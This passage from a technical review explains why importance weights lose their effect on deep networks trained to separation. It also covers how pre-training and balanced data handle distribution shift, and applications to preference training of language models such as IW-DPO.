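|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 84.7 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 90.1 | 61.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 84.1 | 46.5 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | 75.6 | 62.8 |

Accuracy on unseen CIFAR-100 subclasses was 44.8%, against 5% for guessing. This substantial extrapolation explains why the weighting methods did comparatively well on CIFAR-20, but accuracy was still 40 points lower than on seen subclasses. The drop in accuracy is smallest on iNaturalist, where the training set averages 137 species per order. The number of subclasses seems to matter separately from the number of images. Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per broad class fixed and spread them over one to four subclasses.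 Calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 31 points higher on unseen subclasses than on seen ones with one training subclass per broad class, and 23 points higher with four.

Su and colleagues' results also bear on the step where GIW sorts validation images into covered and uncovered. They tested three standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on a larger network, ResNet-50, and measured how often each score ranked an unseen-subclass image as less familiar than a seen one. Chance is 50%. Two scores based on the network's output reached about 70–74% on the three ImageNet-based sets and 56% on iNaturalist. The third, which is based on distances between features and is closer to GIW's detector, reached 45–47%, slightly worse than chance. With a threshold that flags 5% of seen images, the score that uses the network's highest class probability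 caught only 12–16% of the unseen ones on the ImageNet-based sets. Training a network only on broad classes does little to separate their subclasses, so a new subclass ends up among the familiar ones.

Fang and colleagues, by contrast, report two cleanly separated groups of scores on CIFAR-20. One possible reason is that GIW's detector uses features from a network trained for only ten passes over the data, which may not yet have merged the subclasses. Another is that the validation images were copies of training images, which would always have a near-identical neighbour under the narrow kernel. Fang and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set in their 2026 experiments with ADIW. If the covered validation images in the 2023 experiments also came from the training set, the clean separation would be weak evidence that the detector can recognise new photographs of familiar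 subclasses.

A detector as weak as those Su and colleagues tested would leave most uncovered images in the covered group, a larger error than the worst one in the splitting experiment. The unsplit objective from the imbalance runs avoids this risk because it needs no detector.

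## How deep networks respond to weights and to unseen inputs

When whole classes were missing from training, importance weights added little to simply pooling training and test data. One reason is missing support, since reweighting photographs of leopards cannot supply photographs of lions. Another applies even when the training data cover all the test inputs. Weights change a classifier by trading errors on some examples against errors on others, but a deep network can often fit its whole training set, so there are no errors to trade off.

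A network that labels every training photograph correctly has a weighted error of zero under any importance weights. Training continues because it minimises a smoother loss that never reaches zero, and the importance weights can then affect the network only through that loss.

### Why the effect of weights fades

Logistic regression is the simplest case. It gives an input x the score θx + b and predicts its sign. The margin m of a training example is its score multiplied by its label, which is +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The two-class cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is close to exp(−m) when m is large. If θ and b separate the two classes, doubling them leaves the boundary in place but doubles every margin, which lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps increasing the size of θ.

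An importance weight w changes the loss of an example to

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

so it has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5, which is a lot when margins are near 5 and very little when they are near 500.

Suppose there are two training examples, a negative one at x = −1 with weight 1 and a positive one at x = +1 with weight w. For any large slope θ, the best intercept is b = ½ log w, which puts the boundary at −log w / (2θ). Without weights, the boundary is at 0. Under gradient descent, θ is about log(2√w · t) after training time t (the step size times the number of steps).

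| θ | Boundary for w = 256 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | −0.5 | 8 |
| 11.1 | −0.25 | 2,048 |
| 22.2 | −0.125 | 134 million |

The boundary drifts back to 0, where it would have been without weights, but each halving of its distance from 0 takes far longer than the one before. The point 0 is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. Its position depends only on where the examples are, so weighting or duplicating an example doesn't change it.

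Soudry and colleagues proved that linear classifiers in general behave this way when gradient descent minimises cross-entropy on separable data. Later proofs extended the result to deep linear networks. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether it also holds for the networks people use in practice.

### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

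Their main experiment used the 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, 5,000 of each. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 passes over the data with each of 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They measured the share of images that each network labelled "dog" in three sets: the test photographs of cats and dogs, photographs from the other eight classes, and 1,000 images of random noise. The images outside the training classes show whether the weights shifted the decision boundary in regions without training data.

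Early in training, the networks with heavier weights on dogs labelled many more images as dogs. The difference shrank with further training, and by the end the share of "dog" labels had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three kinds of image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting values. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, but changing the weights evidently affected the labels no more than changing the random starting values.

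Byrd and Lipton varied the set-up to see what would preserve the effect of the weights.

| Change to the set-up | Effect of the weights after long training |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large network parameters) | Partly remains |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Fades |
| ResNet with batch normalisation | Remains |
| ResNet without batch normalisation | Fades |
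| 5% of training labels flipped | Fades |
| Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Fades |

The difference between L2 regularisation and dropout fits the explanation from logistic regression, since an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing and dropout does not. The researchers could not explain the result for batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network but did not stop the final layer's parameters from growing large.

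With a penalty of (λ/2)θ² in the two-point example, θ stops growing when θ · exp(θ) = 2√w / λ. For a weight of 256, the boundary ends at −0.44 with λ = 0.01 and at −0.27 with λ = 0.0001. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on λ, which people usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton raise this objection themselves and ask how to choose the penalty that gives the right weighting.

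The fading effect of importance weights during training does not always hurt performance. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the class frequencies, so a network that classified every photograph correctly would need no weights. These networks were only 80–85% accurate, so it still mattered which errors they made. In a test on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with one class weighted more heavily in both the training loss and the test score, weighting raised the score early on, but the benefit disappeared with more training.

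Byrd and Lipton found that deleting training examples had a lasting effect on the networks' predictions, but weighting them did not. When they deleted part of one class, the networks labelled more images as the other class, and down-weighting that larger class did not undo this. They suggest sub-sampling the larger class instead when there are enough data. One reason for the difference is that deleting examples can move the maximum-margin boundary, while positive weights cannot.

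### A replication and its limits

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with a similar network, 500 passes over the data and weights up to 128:1. After about 230 passes, the shares of images labelled "dog" converged to roughly 50% for cats and dogs, 30% for the other eight classes and almost zero for noise. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not.

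The results differ for unequal classes. Vo removed up to 15 of every 16 cat or dog images from the training set and weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct the imbalance, and adding L2 regularisation made no difference. Byrd and Lipton had reported the benefit of L2 regularisation for balanced training data, so Vo's finding limits their result more than it contradicts it. This limit matters in practice because unequal classes are the usual reason for weighting by class. Vo suspects that the varying number of training images contributed, but with three runs per setting the question is still open.

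Weighting did work on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons with a 10:1 imbalance, even for a small neural network that could separate the classes. Slow convergence may explain this, since the learning rate was very low and the two-point example shows that a weight can keep its influence for a long time.

Vo also tested covariate shift by training networks to tell animals from vehicles, changing the proportions of cats, dogs, cars and lorries between training and testing. Test accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights, and in a control with no shift. Guessing would get half the answers right, and the networks of Kumagai and colleagues reached over 80% on animals against vehicles with much worse labels. Vo attributes the low accuracy to the variety within each class, but the control's failure on an easy task suggests a fault in the set-up. The experiment therefore provides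 no evidence about weights under covariate shift.

### Stopping early or changing the loss

The effect of the weights fades slowly, and most training runs stop before it is gone. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights therefore do affect a typical fine-tuned model, by an amount that depends on when training stops, just as it depends on λ with L2 regularisation. One can choose the stopping time or λ by keeping the value that gives the lowest loss on a validation set from the test distribution.

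Another option is to change the loss. The effect fades because cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, which turns a weight into a fixed subtraction. Suppose the loss falls as 1/m instead. Then

w / m = 1 / (m / w)

so a weight now divides the margin, and division matters as much for large margins as for small ones. In the two-point example, the best intercept satisfies (θ + b) / (θ − b) = √w. For a weight of 256 the boundary is at −15/17, or −0.88, for every large θ, and no amount of training moves it back.

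However, a lasting effect is not necessarily the right one. If the loss falls as 1/m³, the same weight puts the boundary at −0.6. The weight moves the boundary permanently under both losses, but we can't tell from the data which boundary is better, because there are no training examples between −1 and +1.

### Weights under label noise

The largest reported gains from weighting deep networks come from data with label noise. The true importance weight of a mislabelled pair is zero, because the pair never occurs at test time. A weight of zero has a lasting effect because it removes the example, much as sub-sampling does. Byrd and Lipton found that their weights had no lasting effect even when they flipped 5% of the labels, but those weights depended only on the class, so a cat mislabelled as a dog had the same weight as a correctly labelled dog.

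DIW and its faster version ADIW estimate weights from the current losses, and under label noise both come close to the ideal weights. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, Fang and colleagues found that DIW gave most mislabelled images a weight near zero. The network then predicted the true labels of those images far more often than the wrong labels in the training set.

The table gives test accuracy with 40% of training labels changed to a different class chosen at random. All the validation labels were correct. "ADIW" is the variant that uses KLIEP.

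| Dataset | Validation data only | No weights | Random weights | DIW | ADIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.3 | 62.9 | 73.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1 | 62.9 | 82.7 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.2 | 38.7 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 11.6 | 57.7 | not reported | too slow | 65.9 |

Random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, contain no information about which labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, they still account for about 20 of ADIW's 24-point gain over unweighted training. When 30% of labels were changed to the next class in a fixed order, random weights scored 88.1% and DIW 88.0%. Random weights probably act as a regulariser that makes it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. Estimated weights have a larger advantage over random weights on Fashion-MNIST (about 16 points) and CIFAR-100 (about 10 points).

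For ImageNet-1K, Fang and colleagues compare ADIW only with unweighted training and with training on the 20,000 validation images. ADIW's variants reached 63.3% to 65.9%, all more than five points above unweighted training. There was no run with random weights, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from identifying the wrong labels.

The ResNets in these experiments used batch normalisation and an L2-type penalty, both of which Byrd and Lipton found to preserve the effect of weights. These cannot fully explain DIW's gains, because the largest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, where the small network had no batch normalisation and almost no penalty.

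Weights help much less when they only rescale correctly labelled examples. In the experiment with clothing classes that were 100 times rarer in training, the true weights gave no higher accuracy than equal weights. When Fang and colleagues raised the ratio to 200, accuracy was 79.1% with equal weights, 80.2% with the true weights and 81.4% with DIW, with a spread between runs of one to two percentage points.

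### What decides predictions on unseen inputs

None of this affects inputs outside the training support. A network still produces some prediction for them, and its starting parameters can matter more than anything in the training set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression. They assume that all training inputs lie in a subspace V of the input space, for example because some features are always zero in training. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. If gradient descent starts from parameters θ_init, with a suitable step size it ends at

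θ̂ = θ*_V + (the part of θ_init perpendicular to V)

where θ*_V lies in V and depends only on the training data.

The proof uses the gradient of the logistic loss, which for each training example is the input vector multiplied by a number. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves θ by a sum of multiples of training inputs. This sum lies in V, so the part of θ perpendicular to V never changes.

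Suppose a pedestrian detector's score is θ₁ times the strength of a person's outline plus θ₂ times the strength of light reflected from headlights. The second feature is zero in every daytime photograph, so training on daytime photographs never changes θ₂. If θ₂ starts at a random value, it may be negative, and reflections would then count as evidence against a pedestrian. A model pre-trained on a large collection that includes night scenes may start with a sensible θ₂, which training on daytime photographs also leaves unchanged.

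Importance weights only change the number that multiplies each input, so they cannot change θ₂ either, just as they could not help a network learn about green and blue digits on Color-MNIST. An L2 penalty does change θ₂, but only by shrinking it towards zero, which erases what pre-training had put there.

The theorem has two limits. First, it assumes that the loss has a minimum, which means that the training data are not separable, whereas the effect of the weights fades when the data are separable. On separable data, the part of θ perpendicular to V still stays fixed, but the part in V keeps growing, so the starting values slowly lose influence on inputs that have components both in V and outside it. Second, V is larger than the training support, because a subspace extends indefinitely in every direction that the training data span. In the four-square problem, the training points on the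 left already vary in both coordinates, so no direction is perpendicular to V. A linear classifier that trains for long enough therefore reaches the same boundary from any starting point, and in the reversed version that boundary is wrong on the right.

### Pre-training on ImageNet variants

The theorem suggests that pre-training should help with inputs unlike those in the training set but do little for a shift within the support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on images. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test images usually have higher accuracy on shifted ones too. For many shifts, models trained from scratch lie close to a straight line when the two accuracies are plotted on a suitable scale. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the value on that line. This measure separates robustness to the shift from higher accuracy overall.

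They made four artificial shifts from ImageNet and fine-tuned two pre-trained vision models on each, in three different ways.

| Change | New kinds of input at test time? | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| A tint that goes with the label in training but not in testing | No | Close to zero |
| Different class frequencies | No | Close to zero |
| A random tint on test images only | Yes | Substantial |
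| Test images upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Natural shifts are harder to classify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues established the line by evaluating 78 models from a public library that had been trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pre-trained models with it. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some pre-trained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original, the best pre-trained model was 1.8 points above it, although the largest had a billion parameters and had been pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs.

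They then used the classifier that tells ImageNet images from shifted ones to divide each shifted set into in-support and out-of-support parts. Pre-training gave much more effective robustness on the out-of-support part than on the in-support part of both ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons. It gave very little on either part of ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet-V2 images are harder and require no real extrapolation. This is plausible, but it means that their split does not reliably pick out the images on which pre-training helps.

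Pre-training supplies a guess about how labels extend to unseen inputs. The guess tends to be good because the pre-training data contain drawings, tinted images and night scenes, along with text or labels that describe them. The impossibility argument still applies, because no one can confirm from a day-only training set that the guess suits a particular task.

### Combining pre-training with balanced data

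Reweighting and pre-training address different failures. Suppose 90% of cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, and these proportions are reversed at test time. All four combinations occur in training, so the correct weights can be computed, and they are 9 for an outdoor cat and 1/9 for an indoor cat. Pre-training helps little here, because a model can still lower its training loss by relying on the background. Pre-training can help when the shift is from day to night photographs, but reweighting cannot, because the training set has no night photographs to weight.

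Some shifts combine unseen inputs with groups that are rare in training. WILDS-FMoW, a collection of satellite images for classifying land use, has training images from 2002–2012 and test images from 2016–2017, and some world regions are much less common in training than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst, using a ResNet-50 trained from scratch as the baseline. They tried starting from a pre-trained network and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data balanced between groups. Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most.

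They also checked which test images each method corrected over 64 runs. Pre-training and retraining the last layer corrected mostly different images, and the combined method corrected most of both sets. This is better evidence for two separate failures than the accuracy figures alone, since methods that fixed the same failure would tend to correct the same images.

Despite its name, deep feature reweighting uses balanced data and does not need to weight the loss. This avoids the problem of fading weights because balancing changes which examples are in the training set. Retraining only one layer also makes it harder for the model to fit every example, so its errors on one group still trade off against its errors on another.

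In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a hair-colour classifier can use gender as a clue. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the whole collection gave it little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of 64 images by taking photographs of women and editing a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning the same model on these 64 images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. The small set removes the bias by leaving out men, which creates a support shift that the model needs pre-training to handle. Models trained from scratch on images made in this way needed many more of them and generalised less well from women to men.

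### Preference data for language models

The same problems arise when developers train a language model on human preferences. A preference example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to give the preferred response a higher probability, relative to a reference model, than the other one. If the prompts, the responses or the users' preferences differ after release, the training examples are no longer representative.

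*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies dynamic weights to this problem. Its method, IW-DPO, uses a small validation set of preference examples from the setting where the model will be used. It compares training and validation examples by either the DPO loss or the pair of rewards that the model implicitly gives the two responses, then multiplies the training losses by the resulting weights, as in DIW.

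Lodkaew and colleagues tested three situations:

- The training data mix helpful but harmful responses with helpful and harmless ones, and the model should be harmless.
- The preference labels come from American and Indian culture, and the model will serve Indian users.
- The prompts come from science and science fiction, and the model will answer science questions.

IW-DPO improved the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response) by about 4% overall compared with standard DPO. The gain was smaller for the cultural preferences. Performance fell as the shift grew more severe. The method used to estimate the density ratio made little difference.

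The method assumes that the training support contains the test support, so it does not apply to test prompts that never occur in training. All three experiments satisfy this assumption because each training set mixes the desired kind of data with another kind. The ideal weights are then zero for the unwanted examples and constant for the rest, so the method works by filtering. If the training set had only science-fiction prompts, there would be nothing to filter, and one would have to train directly on the validation preferences, as GIW does with images outside the training support.

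The meaning of coverage is less obvious for responses. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text a positive probability, so formal coverage of the responses nearly always holds, but most texts are too improbable to appear in any sample. The high-dimensional bell curves had the same problem, since their identical supports were of no practical use.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the problem appears during training itself, because the language model's responses change as it learns. Developers train a reward model on responses from an early version of the language model, and its scores become less accurate as later responses move away from those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects the reward model with importance weights, without new preference labels.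 Estimating the weights is easier here than for photographs, since a language model can compute the probability of any response. But if the new responses resemble nothing in the labelled sample, a few examples will receive almost all the weight.

DPO has no separate reward model but can drift in a similar way. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* attributes part of the drift to preference data that only loosely constrain the model, so probability can move to poor responses that the data do not contain. These responses are uncovered, like the green digits.

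*Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) estimates a DIW-style weight for each training example from a small validation set, and treats a weight far above or below one as a sign that the example does not fit the test distribution. Ordinary importance weighting would instead increase the influence of an example with a weight of 5, because the training set contains too few like it.

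The direct alternative to weighting is to collect prompts that better match the test prompts. In an experiment in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the same language model generated responses to two sets of prompts, one from the collection that supplied the test prompts and one synthetic. Training on the matching prompts gave a higher average reward and win rate.
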